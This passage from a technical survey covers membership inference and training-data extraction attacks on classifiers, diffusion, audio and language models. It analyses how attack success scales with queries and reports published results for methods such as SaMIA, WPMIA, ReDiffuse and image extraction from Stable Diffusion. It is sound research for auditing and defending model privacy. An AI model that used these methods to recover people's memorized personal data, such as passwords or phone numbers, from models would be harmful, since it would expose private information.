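An attacker may have thousands of targets, such as the passages of a book, each with its own p_z. After n attempts at each one, the expected share extracted is the average of 1 − (1 − p_z)^n over all targets. Using the average p_z in the formula instead overestimates this share, as *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) notes for repeated attempts in general. This happens because easy targets raise the average p_z, but extracting them again doesn't increase the share extracted.

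Suppose the p_z values in a collection are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a million to 1. As many targets lie between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, and the average p_z is 7.2%.

| Attempts per target (n) | Share extracted | Share if every p_z were 7.2% | Queries per new target at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 14 |
| 10 | 21% | 53% | 140 |
| 100 | 38% | 99.9% | 1,400 |
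| 1,000 | 54% | 100% | 14,000 |

After the first few attempts, each tenfold increase in n adds about 17 percentage points to the share of targets produced, because n attempts almost always produce targets whose p_z is well above 1/n and almost never produce those whose p_z is well below it. Raising n from 100 to 1,000 lowers this boundary from 1% to 0.1%, and each tenfold reduction covers the same share of the collection.

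However, the number of queries needed to extract each new target rises in proportion to n. The share of targets that first appear on the nth attempt is about 1/(13.8n), where 13.8 is the natural logarithm of a million. An attacker who can recognize successes saves some queries by dropping targets already extracted. At the thousandth attempt, fewer than half of the targets remain, which reduces the number of queries per new target from about 14,000 to 6,300.

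In the two-noise example of membership inference, queries beyond the first hundred could raise the AUC by at most about 0.01. In this extraction example, however, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts extracts another sixth of the collection, and the curve flattens only when n approaches a million, the reciprocal of the smallest p_z.

How fast a real curve rises depends on how many targets have very small probabilities. The same average has been studied for language models that repeatedly attempt maths and programming problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that the share of problems solved at least once often follows an exponentiated power law, in which the logarithm of the share follows a power law in the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that such a law arises exactly when the success probabilities follow a power law near zero.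 If their density there is proportional to p^(α−1), the share still missing after n attempts shrinks as n^(−α) for large n, a result that *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) also derives. With α = 0.5, halving the missing share takes four times as many attempts, and with α = 0.25 it takes sixteen times as many. The evenly spread collection is close to the limit α = 0, where progress is slowest but lasts longest. The extraction rates that Hayes and colleagues measured also rise roughly with the logarithm of n.

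A true ceiling exists only if some targets have a p_z of exactly zero. Top-k sampling creates such targets, because a single token outside the k most likely ones makes the whole text unreachable. When Hayes and colleagues sampled from the top 40 tokens of Pythia 2.8B, about 9,000 of 10,000 email passages were unreachable. A larger k can make such texts reachable, but usually lowers the p_z of texts that the model already reproduces easily. A larger k therefore suits attacks that make many queries better than attacks that make few.

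### Why it matters whether the attacker can check answers

The formulas count an attack as successful if the target appears anywhere among the answers. This is the right measure for an attacker who can recognize the target, for example by trying each answer as a password on a login page, because one correct answer among a thousand wrong ones is then enough. It is also right for an auditor who already has the original text and can compare the answers with it.

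An attacker who cannot check the model's answers must pick one of them, and more queries may not help them pick correctly. Suppose a model that is asked for someone's phone number returns the true number 5% of the time, one particular wrong number 8% of the time, and a different wrong number each remaining time. After 100 queries, the probability that the true number has appeared at least once is 99.4%, but an attacker who picks the most frequent answer chooses the true number only about one time in five. After 1,000 queries, the true number has almost certainly appeared, but the chance of choosing it has fallen below 1%, because a larger sample makes the more common wrong number more likely to be the most frequent answer.

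Bay and Yearick find the same split in the maths experiment. After 256 attempts, a correct answer had appeared for 88% of the problems, but the most frequent answer was correct for only 45%. The second figure had levelled off by about 64 attempts. As attempts accumulate, the success rate of choosing the most frequent answer approaches the share of problems on which the model's most probable answer is correct.

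An attacker who cannot check candidates could instead rank them by a membership score. Their results then depend on how well that score separates members from non-members, so the limits of membership inference also limit this kind of extraction. In many real situations, the attacker can check only a limited number of candidates. If a login page locks after five wrong passwords, the true password must be among the attacker's top five candidates, and every further query to the model adds mostly wrong candidates to the list.

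### Sampling without a chosen target

An attacker with no particular text in mind can send many different prompts and keep any output that matches known training data. A hit is an output that contains a memorized string, and its value depends on whether the string is new to the attacker. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, separate the rate of hits from the share of hits that are new. The rate stays constant as long as the attacker keeps prompting in the same way, but the share falls as repeats accumulate.

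Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and count the marked ones in a second catch. The method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, but a model produces some memorized strings far more often than others. Suppose a model has 100 common strings, each accounting for 0.5% of hits, and 10,000 rare ones, each accounting for 0.005%. Two batches of 1,000 hits would each contain about 587 different strings, with about 122 in both. The method would then give an estimate of 587 × 587 / 122, or about 2,800 strings, when the true total is 10,100.

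Nasr and colleagues instead use the Good-Turing estimate, which does not require equal probabilities. I. J. Good published it in 1953, and *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to his wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing. Under this estimate, the chance that the next hit is new is about the number of strings seen exactly once divided by the total number of hits. The expected figures for the imaginary model are as follows.

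| Hits so far | Different strings | Strings seen once | Estimated chance that the next hit is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 587 | 479 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 4,035 | 3,033 | 30% |
| 100,000 | 10,033 | 337 | 0.3% |

This works because a hit's string is missing from the other N − 1 hits exactly when it occurs once among all N. The share of such hits therefore estimates the chance that a new hit adds a new string to a collection of N − 1. A string that accounts for a fraction q of hits occurs exactly once with probability Nq(1 − q)^(N−1). Summing over all strings and dividing by N gives Σ q(1 − q)^(N−1), which is the chance that a new hit brings a string absent from N − 1 earlier ones. *Forking* (2026) states this identity, which holds exactly on average if the hits are independent.

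The denominator is the total number of hits, including repeats. Nasr and colleagues report that over 93% of the distinct memorized strings they obtained from ChatGPT appeared only once, and another 4% twice. If the remaining 3% appeared four times each on average, strings seen once would make up about 82% of all hits. By that estimate, when the researchers stopped, the next hit had roughly a four in five chance of being a new string.

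Clustered hits distort the estimated chance of finding something new. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* found the estimate inaccurate in tests on ordinary text and suggested that this was because words tend to occur in clumps. The same problem arises when a model outputs a memorized string twice in one answer. The string no longer counts as seen once, although the attacker obtained it in only one query, so the estimate is too low. Counting each string at most once per answer removes this error.

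The estimate applies only to the next hit. To project further ahead, Nasr and colleagues simulate that hit from the estimated probabilities, update the counts and repeat. When they started from too few real hits, their projections were consistently lower than the number of strings that further sampling found.

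## Experiments on classifiers, image generators and audio generators

In theory, membership scores level off as queries accumulate, while extraction keeps finding new items, though each one takes more queries. Researchers can test this properly only on models whose training data they know, since otherwise they can't be sure which items are members. Much of the experimental work dates from 2019 to 2024 and used small models, so it is better evidence of how results change with the number of queries than of how much training data today's commercial systems leak.

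### Repeated queries to classifiers

Some of the clearest measurements come from classifiers, which assign each item to one of several categories. Attacks on them often use the model's confidence, because a model tends to be more confident about items it was trained on. A service can hide the confidence and return only the chosen label, but Rahimian, Orekondy and Fritz (2020), in *Sampling Attacks*, showed that an attacker can recover much of the hidden information with repeated queries. The attacker requests labels for many slightly altered copies of the item. The membership score is the share of copies that receive the most common label. The attacker alters images by adding random noise to every pixel, and records made up of yes-or-no entries by flipping a small share of the entries.

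The table shows the AUC for different numbers of altered copies and the AUC of an attack that uses the model's confidence directly. The first two datasets contain small photographs, and the others contain yes-or-no records of purchases, hospital stays and visited places.

| Dataset | 10 queries | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | Probability access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
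| CIFAR-100 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Purchase100 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Texas100 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Location | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Going from 10 to 100 queries adds between 0.03 and 0.10, and the next 900 queries add at most 0.02. The CIFAR-100 results fit the two-noise model well, since a curve fitted to the first two values predicts 0.67 for the third. The Texas100 results do not fit the model, because they rise as steeply as if there were no record-level noise, then stop rising. One possible reason is that a score based on ten labels can take only ten values, so many members and non-members get the same score.

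On the three datasets of yes-or-no records, the attack comes within 0.01 of the result of an attack that sees the model's probabilities. On photographs, even 1,000 queries recover only about two-thirds of that attack's advantage over guessing. More queries give a more precise measure of how consistently the model labels altered copies of an item, but this differs from its confidence in the original. The two are close if small alterations leave the item recognizable to the model. Rahimian and colleagues suggest that the method works best for Location because its records have the fewest entries. Each has 446, so flipping 1.5% of them changes about seven. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Texas100 records have 6,169 entries and the attack works almost as well there as it does with access to probabilities.

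Choosing the wrong amount of alteration can lower the AUC as much as losing most of the queries. On Texas100, flipping 0.5% of the entries works best. With 100 queries, flipping 1.5% instead lowers the AUC from 0.63 to 0.54, the same AUC as with ten well-chosen queries.

Rahimian and colleagues also tested two defences against the attack that uses 100 queries. One replaced a quarter of the returned labels with random wrong ones and lowered the AUC on Location from 0.89 to 0.80. The other added noise during training and lowered the AUC to 0.61, although the noise was far too weak for a meaningful differential privacy guarantee. The two-noise model predicts that adding noise during training works better than changing the returned labels.

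An attacker who can see the model's output probabilities needs fewer queries. In *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?*, He, Yang and colleagues (2024) averaged a classifier's scores over altered copies of each image and found that four queries gave most of the gain from averaging. Carlini and colleagues had earlier suggested that altered copies help because the model saw similar ones during training, and He, Yang and colleagues take the diminishing returns as evidence against this. But the returns would diminish either way, because all copies of an item share its record-level noise.

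Improving the score helped more than adding queries. With eight queries per image on CIFAR-10, the attack by He and colleagues identified 5.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An attack based on Carlini and colleagues' method identified 2.2% with the same number of queries and many more reference models. He and colleagues' attack did better because it used a small network trained on both the original loss and the loss calibrated against other models. A very high original loss is strong evidence of non-membership, and calibration discards that evidence.

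### Counting generated images near the target

Image generators do not classify a chosen picture, so an attacker may have nothing to work with except the images they produce. Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, developed an attack for this situation. They tested it on two older kinds of generator: generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn by trying to fool a discriminator, and variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn to compress images into short codes and rebuild them. The attack has four steps:

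1. Generate a large number of images without reference to any target.
2. Measure the distance from each generated image to each candidate. For handwritten digits, the best measure first reduced every image to 40 numbers describing its main features.
3. Choose a radius, and give each candidate a score equal to the share of generated images within that radius.
4. Label the half of the candidates with the highest scores as members, since half of the test set consists of members.

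The attack uses the same generated images for every candidate, so the number of queries is the total for all candidates.

The choice of radius affects both the accuracy and the number of images needed. A wide radius, covering the closest 10% of all distances, gave its best accuracy with 3,000 images, the smallest number tested. A radius covering 1% levelled off at about 10,000 images. A radius covering 0.1% was more accurate than both and was still improving at a million images. With a wide radius, the attacker needs few images to get a precise count, but the count mostly reflects how typical the candidate looks. A narrow radius isolates the near-copies that distinguish members, but these are rare, so the attacker needs many more images. A version of the attack that gave some weight to every generated image, however distant, did no better than guessing.

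The most successful rule measured the distance from each candidate to its nearest generated image and set the radius to the median of those distances. Exactly half of the candidates then have at least one generated image within the radius, and the attack labels those as members. The number of nearby images no longer matters, so this is equivalent to scoring each candidate by its closest match, as in attacks on text that keep only the maximum score.

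This rule classified 59.9% of candidates correctly against a VAE trained on 6,000 handwritten digits when it used a million generated images, and 59.8% when it used ten million. The second figure comes from only 20 runs and has an uncertainty of 3.5 points, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed. Doubling the training set had a much clearer effect, lowering accuracy to 57%, and doubling it again lowered accuracy to 51%, barely better than guessing. Hilprecht and colleagues also found GANs less vulnerable than VAEs.

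An attacker who can feed the target into the model does better than one who can only collect random images, almost all of which are irrelevant to the target. For VAEs, Hilprecht and colleagues repeatedly had the model compress and rebuild the target, then averaged the reconstruction errors. This attack reached about 70% accuracy on the same digits, and preliminary tests gave good results with as few as 300 reconstructions.

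### Averaging over noise in diffusion models

Most of the later experiments concern diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. During training, the program takes an image x, adds random noise e at a level t, and asks the network f to predict the noise. The loss is the squared error of that prediction:

L(x, t, e) = ‖e − f(√a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · e, t)‖²

The number a_t falls from 1 to 0 as t rises, so the input ranges from the clean image to pure noise. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time.

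An image's loss therefore depends on the noise level and on the particular noise drawn at that level, which is a source of query noise.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) tested how the amount of noise added to an image affects membership inference. They trained 16 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and used them as shadow models to calibrate each image's loss. Of 1,000 noise levels, those between 50 and 300 worked best. With too little noise, the model can easily predict the noise for any image, and with too much, the image is no longer recognizable. At level 100, the attack identified 71% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models*, Matsumoto, Miura and Yanai (2023) also found that intermediate noise levels were the most vulnerable.

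Averaging helped a great deal at stricter thresholds. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues increased the number of noise draws from one to 20 and also averaged over mirrored copies of each image, because the models had seen mirrored images in training. Together, these changes raised the true-positive rate from 7% to 44% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This is probably because an unlucky draw occasionally gives a non-member an extreme score, so an attacker who wants very few false positives must set a threshold that also excludes most members. Averaging removes many of these extreme scores. It is more useful here because the shadow models had already reduced record-level noise.

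The amount of training mattered even more. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 5% of members after a model had processed 5 million training images (about 200 passes over its data) and 99% after 102 million (about 4,000 passes). Even in this controlled setting, some images had no clear membership status, because the model might have trained on an identical copy of an image that counted as a non-member. The hardest images to classify were all duplicates.

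These attacks require the attacker to choose the noise and see the network's prediction, which commercial services rarely allow. Some services do produce variations of an uploaded image by adding noise to it and then removing the noise. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for Diffusion Models*, used this feature in an attack called ReDiffuse. The attacker requests several variations of the target image, averages them and compares the average with the original.

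Averaging the variations before measuring their distance from the original can reduce differences between items that averaging the separate distances would leave in place. Suppose that each variation differs from the original by a fixed error, which is smaller for members, plus a random error. The fixed error contributes 1 to the squared distance for a member and 4 for a non-member, and the random error contributes 100 for both. Measuring each variation separately gives average squared distances of 101 and 104, no matter how many variations the attacker requests. If the random contribution differs by 10% from one original to another, that difference of 10 easily hides the gap of 3 between members and non-members. Averaging 100 variations first reduces the random contribution from 100 to 1, so the squared distances become 2 and 5, and a 10% difference in the random contribution is only 0.1.

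Li, Dong and colleagues prove that if the network's errors on members average out to zero, the chance that the averaged image differs from the original by more than any given amount falls exponentially with the number of variations. They acknowledge that zero average error is a strong assumption, and expect members in practice to have only a smaller fixed error than non-members. In that case, further variations add little once the random part of the error is small.

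With ten variations per image, ReDiffuse reached an AUC of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on CIFAR-100. Three attacks that need the network's predictions reached 0.95 on CIFAR-10, but one of them identified 50.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 40.7% for ReDiffuse. Part of ReDiffuse's accuracy came from a second network, which the researchers trained to recognize members using a fifth of the images, whose membership they already knew. An outsider would have to train this network on substitute data, such as images from a shadow model.

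### When extra queries make the attack worse

More recent work has tried to get more information from fewer queries. Li, Yu and Xu (2025), in *Noise Aggregation Analysis Driven by Small-Noise Injection*, add a small amount of noise to the target image once, then have the model predict the noise at five successive levels as it cleans the image. Their score measures how similar the five predictions are. They assume that a model's predictions are more consistent on images it was trained on.

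They compared this with three earlier attacks on the same diffusion models. GAN-Leaks, designed in 2020 for GANs, tests how closely the generator can reproduce the target. The loss attack measures one prediction error, and SecMI measures the error at an intermediate stage after taking the image through several noise levels.

| Attack | Queries per image | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, CIFAR-100 | AUC, Tiny-ImageNet |
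|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-Leaks | 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Loss | 1 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| SecMI | 12 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Noise aggregation | 5 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The attack with the most queries did worst, and on two datasets it did no better than guessing. The attacks in the table differ in their kind of access as well as their number of queries, because all except GAN-Leaks use the network's predictions. Small differences between studies also mean little. SecMI reached 0.95 on CIFAR-10 in the tests by Li, Dong and colleagues but only 0.88 here, where every attack used a simple threshold, without a second network trained on known members.

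Li, Yu and Xu also varied the number of predictions in their own attack. Accuracy rose from 88.8% with two predictions to 90.1% with five, then fell to 87.5% with eight. The true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate changed more sharply, rising from 25.5% to 29.7% and then falling to 17.7%. They explain that the image changes as the model removes noise, so the first and last of many predictions differ even for members. Each new query changes what the score measures, and giving the later, less informative predictions the same weight as the earlier ones weakens the evidence. Averaging the answers to repeated identical queries would not have this effect. An attacker with more queries available could avoid the loss by repeating the five-prediction test with fresh noise.

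Noise aggregation had a smaller advantage over the single-query loss attack on Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model with a far larger training set. Its AUC was 0.65 for version 1.4 and 0.66 for version 1.5, compared with 0.64 for the loss attack on both. At a false-positive rate of 1%, noise aggregation identified only about 8% of members, while the loss attack identified 24%. These results may be too high because the members and non-members came from different image collections, and the attacks may have partly detected that difference.

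### Audio generators

Tests on audio show the same contrast between small and large training sets. In *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues (2025) attacked four open models. They used each model's training data as members and held-out test data from the same source as non-members. AudioGen and FIGARO generate sound or music one token at a time, as language models generate text, while AudioLDM2 and TANGO are diffusion models.

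| Model | Training data | Best single-item AUC |
|---|---|---|
| AudioGen | 4,000 hours | 0.55 |
| FIGARO | 176,000 music files | 0.52 |
| AudioLDM2 | 29,500 hours | 0.55 |
| TANGO | 46,000 clips | 0.71 |

The attacks on the first three models were little better than guessing. Proboszcz and colleagues attribute the stronger result for TANGO to its smaller training set. TANGO trained on roughly 130 hours of audio, in clips of about ten seconds each, while AudioLDM2 trained on more than 200 times as much.

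One study of audio diffusion models compared a loss attack at a single noise level with one that combined ten levels spread across the whole range. On TANGO, the combined attack had an AUC of 0.69, slightly below the single-level attack's 0.71. On AudioLDM2, it raised the AUC from 0.52 to 0.55 and the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate from zero to 3.5%. Varied queries can thus add some information when the single-level score is very weak, but most of the ten levels lie outside the range that worked best for images. Pooling scores over many recordings from one collection gave much stronger evidence than any test of a single recording.

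### Extracting images

Requiring a pixel-for-pixel match is too strict a test for extraction, so Nasr, Hayes and colleagues counted a generated image as a copy if its root-mean-square pixel difference from a training image was at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. They applied this test to Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on 160 million captioned images.

The researchers first searched the training data for images that appeared many times in nearly identical form, because models are much more likely to memorize duplicates. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images and generated 500 images from each, or 175 million images. They then looked for copies without using the training images, relying on the fact that a caption normally produces a different picture each time. If at least ten of the 500 images were nearly identical, they predicted that the model had memorized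 the image. To avoid matching pictures that merely shared a plain background, they divided each image into 16 tiles and compared each pair of images by their least similar pair of tiles.

Requiring ten matches reduces false positives but misses images that the model produces less often. If a caption returns the memorized image 4% of the time, 500 attempts almost always produce at least ten copies. At 2%, the chance of ten copies is 54%, and at 1% it is 3%, although the chance of at least one copy is still 99%. An outsider who relies on repetition would miss a single copy, which someone who already has the training image could recognize.

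The attack found 94 images that met the distance rule, about one for every 1.9 million images generated. A visual check of the 1,000 highest-ranked candidates found more than a dozen further near-copies. The ranking was still accurate. The 50 most confident predictions contained no false positives, and the researchers could recover every memorized image they had found while keeping more than half of their predictions correct.

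*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) achieved results comparable to the earlier attack's while running the network several orders of magnitude less often. It also identified "template verbatims", which are generated images that copy a training image largely intact but change part of it. Comparing whole images can miss these copies, so Webster searched for the matching original and masked the parts that varied. He found template verbatims even in systems whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data, and extracted images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4, among others.

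Nasr, Hayes and colleagues also attacked Imagen, a larger, non-public Google model. They generated 500 images for each of the 1,000 most duplicated captions and extracted 23 training images, or one for every 22,000 generated. The success rate per caption was far higher than for Stable Diffusion, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the Stable Diffusion test covered 350,000 captions, including many for images with fewer duplicates. In a separate test that gives a clearer comparison, Imagen reproduced three of the 500 most unusual images in its training data, each of which appeared only once, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000 unusual images.

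To measure how much a model memorizes in total, the researchers generated about a million images from the 16 models trained on halves of CIFAR-10 and searched the training set for matches. Distance alone couldn't identify matches, because almost any picture of a blue sky is close to many others. They therefore counted a match only if the generated image was much closer to its nearest training image than to the next nearest ones. They found 1,280 different training images this way, 2.5% of the dataset. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that such a search requires the training set and several models trained on different parts of it, neither of which an outsider would normally have.

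Attacks on single models extracted fewer images. A million images generated by each of two publicly available diffusion models included 232 and 301 training images, and the same number from each of five GANs included between 49 and 150. Different models memorized many of the same images. Of 361 images that a GAN had memorized in a separate test, 244 were also among the 1,280 from the diffusion models, when only about ten would be expected by chance. Some images are thus much easier to extract than others, even across different kinds of model.

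Removing duplicates from the training data reduced extraction only moderately. After the researchers removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and trained again, a million generated images still contained 986 training images.

In another experiment, they gave a CIFAR-10 model half of an image and had it fill in the rest 5,000 times. An attacker cannot check which completion is right, so they ranked the completions by a membership score and kept the best ten. The score divided each completion's loss on the target model by its loss on a model that had not trained on the image. Across the 100 images tested, the selected completions were much closer to the original when the target model had trained on it. For images outside the training data, the ranking helped little because the model had not memorized them.

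## Benchmark tests on language models that return only text

Most of the accurate attacks on image generators used the network's own predictions. Commercial language models often return only text, so an attacker has to use samples to estimate probabilities that could otherwise be read directly. Some attacks compare whole continuations with the true ending of a text, some sample one word at a time, and others use multiple-choice questions. The number of samples worth collecting depends mainly on the score the attacker computes from them.

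Many of the tests use WikiMIA, a set of short Wikipedia texts about events. Texts from before 2017 count as members and texts from 2023 or later as non-members, so an attack may score well by detecting differences in date and topic. The results are therefore better for comparing attacks and sample counts than for judging how well any attack detects membership.

### Comparing whole continuations

Kaneko, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling-based Pseudo-Likelihood for Membership Inference Attacks*, introduced an attack called SaMIA. The attacker sends the first half of a text m times and compares each continuation g with the true second half s. The score is the average overlap:

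SaMIA = (1/m) Σ R(g, s),

where R is the share of the words in s that also occur in g. Exact copies of s are usually too rare to count, so SaMIA counts shared words instead. With more samples, the average approaches the expected overlap, which, as Niu and colleagues point out, is not a likelihood. A text full of common words can get a high score from a model that never trained on it.

With ten samples per text, SaMIA had average AUCs of 0.60 to 0.66 on four open models with six to seven billion parameters. The best attack with access to the models' probabilities had average AUCs of 0.56 to 0.69. Longer texts were easier to classify. On OPT-6.7B, the AUC rose from 0.55 for 32-word texts to 0.80 for 256-word texts, although the longest group contained only 82 texts. Kaneko and colleagues also multiplied each overlap by the compressed size of the continuation, so that repetitive output counted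 for less. This raised the average AUC on OPT-6.7B from 0.66 to 0.71.

The N-Gram Coverage Attack by Hallinan and colleagues ignores scattered words and counts only unbroken runs. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, and the coverage of the true ending s by a continuation g is

Cov(g, s) = (words of s inside a run of at least L words that also occurs in g) / (words in s).

In the earlier example about Marta's bottles, the true ending is "green bottles on the sill before the ferry turned north." If the model continues with "shoes on the step and turned before the rain," half of the ending's ten words occur in the continuation, so SaMIA would give it an overlap of 0.5. With L = 3, the coverage is zero because no three consecutive words match. Coverage thus filters out much of the overlap that any fluent English sentence would produce. Hallinan and colleagues then keep the highest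 coverage among the continuations rather than the average.

One test of the attack used BookMIA, a set of 512-word extracts from 100 books. Half of the extracts come from famous works that were probably in the training data of GPT-3.5, and half from books published later. With 100 continuations per extract, the attack had an AUC of 0.84 on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.91 on GPT-3.5 Instruct. On WikiMIA, with 50 continuations, its AUC was only 0.60 to 0.65 on the LLaMA models.

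*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) computes several scores from the same continuations, including SaMIA's average and a pooled version of the maximum, which measures how much of the true ending appears in at least one continuation. Another score, self-concentration, measures how closely the continuations resemble one another and doesn't use the true ending. It relies on the same idea as the search for captions that make an image generator return nearly identical pictures. But on a benchmark whose members and non-members came from the same source, none of these scores significantly improved on a classifier that used the target text but no model queries. The pooled score raised that classifier's AUC by 0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.009 to 0.024.

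### Sampling one word at a time

In their attack, SimMIA, Yi and Li sample one word at a time because whole continuations drift away from the text being tested. For example, if a model has an 80% chance of producing each correct word after the correct preceding text, only 33% of continuations match after five words and 11% after ten. Sampling whole continuations instead, with the rest of the attack unchanged, lowered the AUC on Pythia 6.9B from 0.70 to 0.56 for 32-word texts and from 0.73 to 0.48 for 128-word texts.

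SimMIA gives partial credit for words of similar meaning. A separate program converts each word into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists, written cos below, is 1 for identical words and close to 0 for unrelated ones. With M sampled words v at a position whose true word is w, the score for that position is

s(w) = (1/M) Σ (cos(w, v) + 1)/2.

The attacker computes this score twice, once with the preceding words alone and once with a block A of known non-member texts placed in front of them. For a text of L words, the membership score is

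SimMIA = −(1/L) Σ s(w, with A) / s(w, without A).

The added text disturbs predictions more on members, so their ratios are lower, and the minus sign makes their membership scores higher. Yi and Li also tested a version that counts only exact matches. It did better than the partial-credit version on WikiMIA but worse on MIMIR, a benchmark that includes code, scientific papers and forum posts. On MIMIR, the average AUC for Pythia 6.9B was 0.62 with exact matches and 0.70 with partial credit.

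Niu and colleagues' attack, WPMIA, samples words in the same way but tries to recover the log-likelihood that an attacker with probability access would compute. It first estimates the probability of each word:

p(w) = (1/M) Σ exp((cos(w, v) − 1)/h).

The number h controls how much credit a near-match gets. At the usual setting of 0.2, a sampled word with a similarity of 0.8 counts as 0.37 of a match, and an unrelated word counts as 0.007. SimMIA would give the same two words 0.9 and 0.5, so its scores differ much less between well-predicted and badly predicted words.

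WPMIA next averages the logarithms over the text:

ℓ = (1/L) Σ log(10⁻⁸ + p(w)).

The attacker calculates ℓ three times: without added text (ℓ₀), after a block of known non-members (ℓ_A) and after a block of known members (ℓ_B). The membership score is

WPMIA = (ℓ_A − ℓ_B) / ℓ₀.

For example, a member with ℓ₀ = −2.0, ℓ_A = −2.6 and ℓ_B = −2.1 has a score of (−2.6 + 2.1)/(−2.0) = 0.25. If each block lowers a non-member's value to −2.2, its score is 0.

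This comparison accounts for most of WPMIA's accuracy. For 64-word texts on Pythia 6.9B, the estimated log-likelihood alone had an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. Adding the non-member block raised it to 0.77, and adding the member block raised it to 0.87. The order of the calculation also matters. When Niu and colleagues computed the ratio for each word and then averaged the ratios, the AUC fell to 0.49. A word that the model predicts almost perfectly has a log-probability close to zero, and dividing by it can produce a ratio so large that it dominates the average.

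An outsider may struggle to assemble suitable blocks. On WikiMIA, Niu and colleagues used a block of seven known members and a block of seven known non-members. For 32-word texts, swapping one text between the blocks lowered the AUC from 0.85 to 0.80, and swapping three lowered it to 0.49. Correctly labelled code files from GitHub gave only 0.57, because they had little in common with the Wikipedia targets. Blocks written with the help of language models gave 0.75, which may be more realistic for an attacker who knows nothing about the training data.

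SimMIA's performance also depends on which non-members are in its block. Yi and Li found that it had an AUC of 0.78 when they chose the non-members most similar to each 32-word target, and 0.58 when they chose the least similar.

### When more samples stop helping

SaMIA levels off after the fewest samples. On OPT-6.7B, Kaneko and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.61 with one sample and 0.64 with two, and the improvement faded after five. On Pythia 6.9B, Yi and Li found no gain beyond ten. Yi and Li report that SimMIA improves until about 30 samples per word, while Niu and colleagues report about 50, but the difference hardly matters because the curve is almost flat in that range. WPMIA improves until about 70 samples per word and levels off at an AUC near 0.85.

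Niu and colleagues also compared the attacks at roughly equal numbers of generated tokens, again using 32-word texts and Pythia 6.9B. The numbers in brackets are samples per text for SaMIA and samples per word for the other two attacks.

| Generated tokens per text | SaMIA | SimMIA | WPMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,300 | 0.51 (10) | 0.70 (30) | 0.81 (20) |
| 12,600 | 0.51 (20) | 0.71 (60) | 0.83 (40) |
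| 21,000 | 0.51 (34) | 0.71 (100) | 0.85 (67) |

SaMIA's continuations averaged more than 600 tokens in this test, although the true endings were about 16 words long. Such long continuations contain many common words regardless of what the model has memorized, which may be one reason SaMIA did no better than guessing. Hallinan and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting each continuation to the length of the true ending.

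Increasing the number of samples per word from 20 to 67 raised WPMIA's AUC but did not help it identify members with high confidence. Its true-positive rate at a 5% false-positive rate fell slightly, from 28.7% to 27.1%. The extra samples must have improved the ranking of less clear-cut texts.

WPMIA's AUC with few samples is uncertain. In a separate test on the same model and text length, Niu and colleagues averaged five runs and found an AUC of 0.68 with 10 samples, 0.72 with 20, 0.81 with 50, 0.83 with 70 and 0.84 with 100. The AUC with 20 samples is well below the 0.81 in the table, and they do not explain the difference. The results of the two tests are very close at 70 samples and above.

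The five-run averages fit the two-noise model well. A curve fitted to the values for 10 and 100 samples predicts 0.81 for 50 and 0.83 for 70, which match the observed values. The curve also implies a ceiling of about 0.90, but the gains after 70 samples were somewhat smaller than it predicts, so the true ceiling is probably lower.

The same model may explain why WPMIA, the better score, benefits from more samples. Each SaMIA continuation already averages over many words, so query noise is small compared with record-level noise, the differences in predictability between texts. A few samples remove most of the query noise, and the remaining errors come from record-level noise. WPMIA compares the two blocks, which cancels part of the record-level noise and leaves query noise as a larger share of the total. Halving record-level noise quadruples the number of queries needed to get equally close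 to the ceiling. WPMIA also needs more samples because its log-likelihoods depend heavily on rare words.

With N-gram coverage, by contrast, Hallinan and colleagues found that the AUC rose with the number of continuations for every measure of overlap they tried on BookMIA, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the target. They name no point at which it stops rising. They attribute the rise to more samples giving a more accurate picture of the model's output distribution, but this would apply equally to SaMIA. A more likely reason is that N-gram coverage uses the maximum overlap, so each further continuation is another chance to obtain a near-copy, as in extraction. Models are also more likely to have memorized passages from famous books than ordinary Wikipedia text. The AUC should stop rising once most memorized passages have produced a near-copy.

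### Multiple-choice questions

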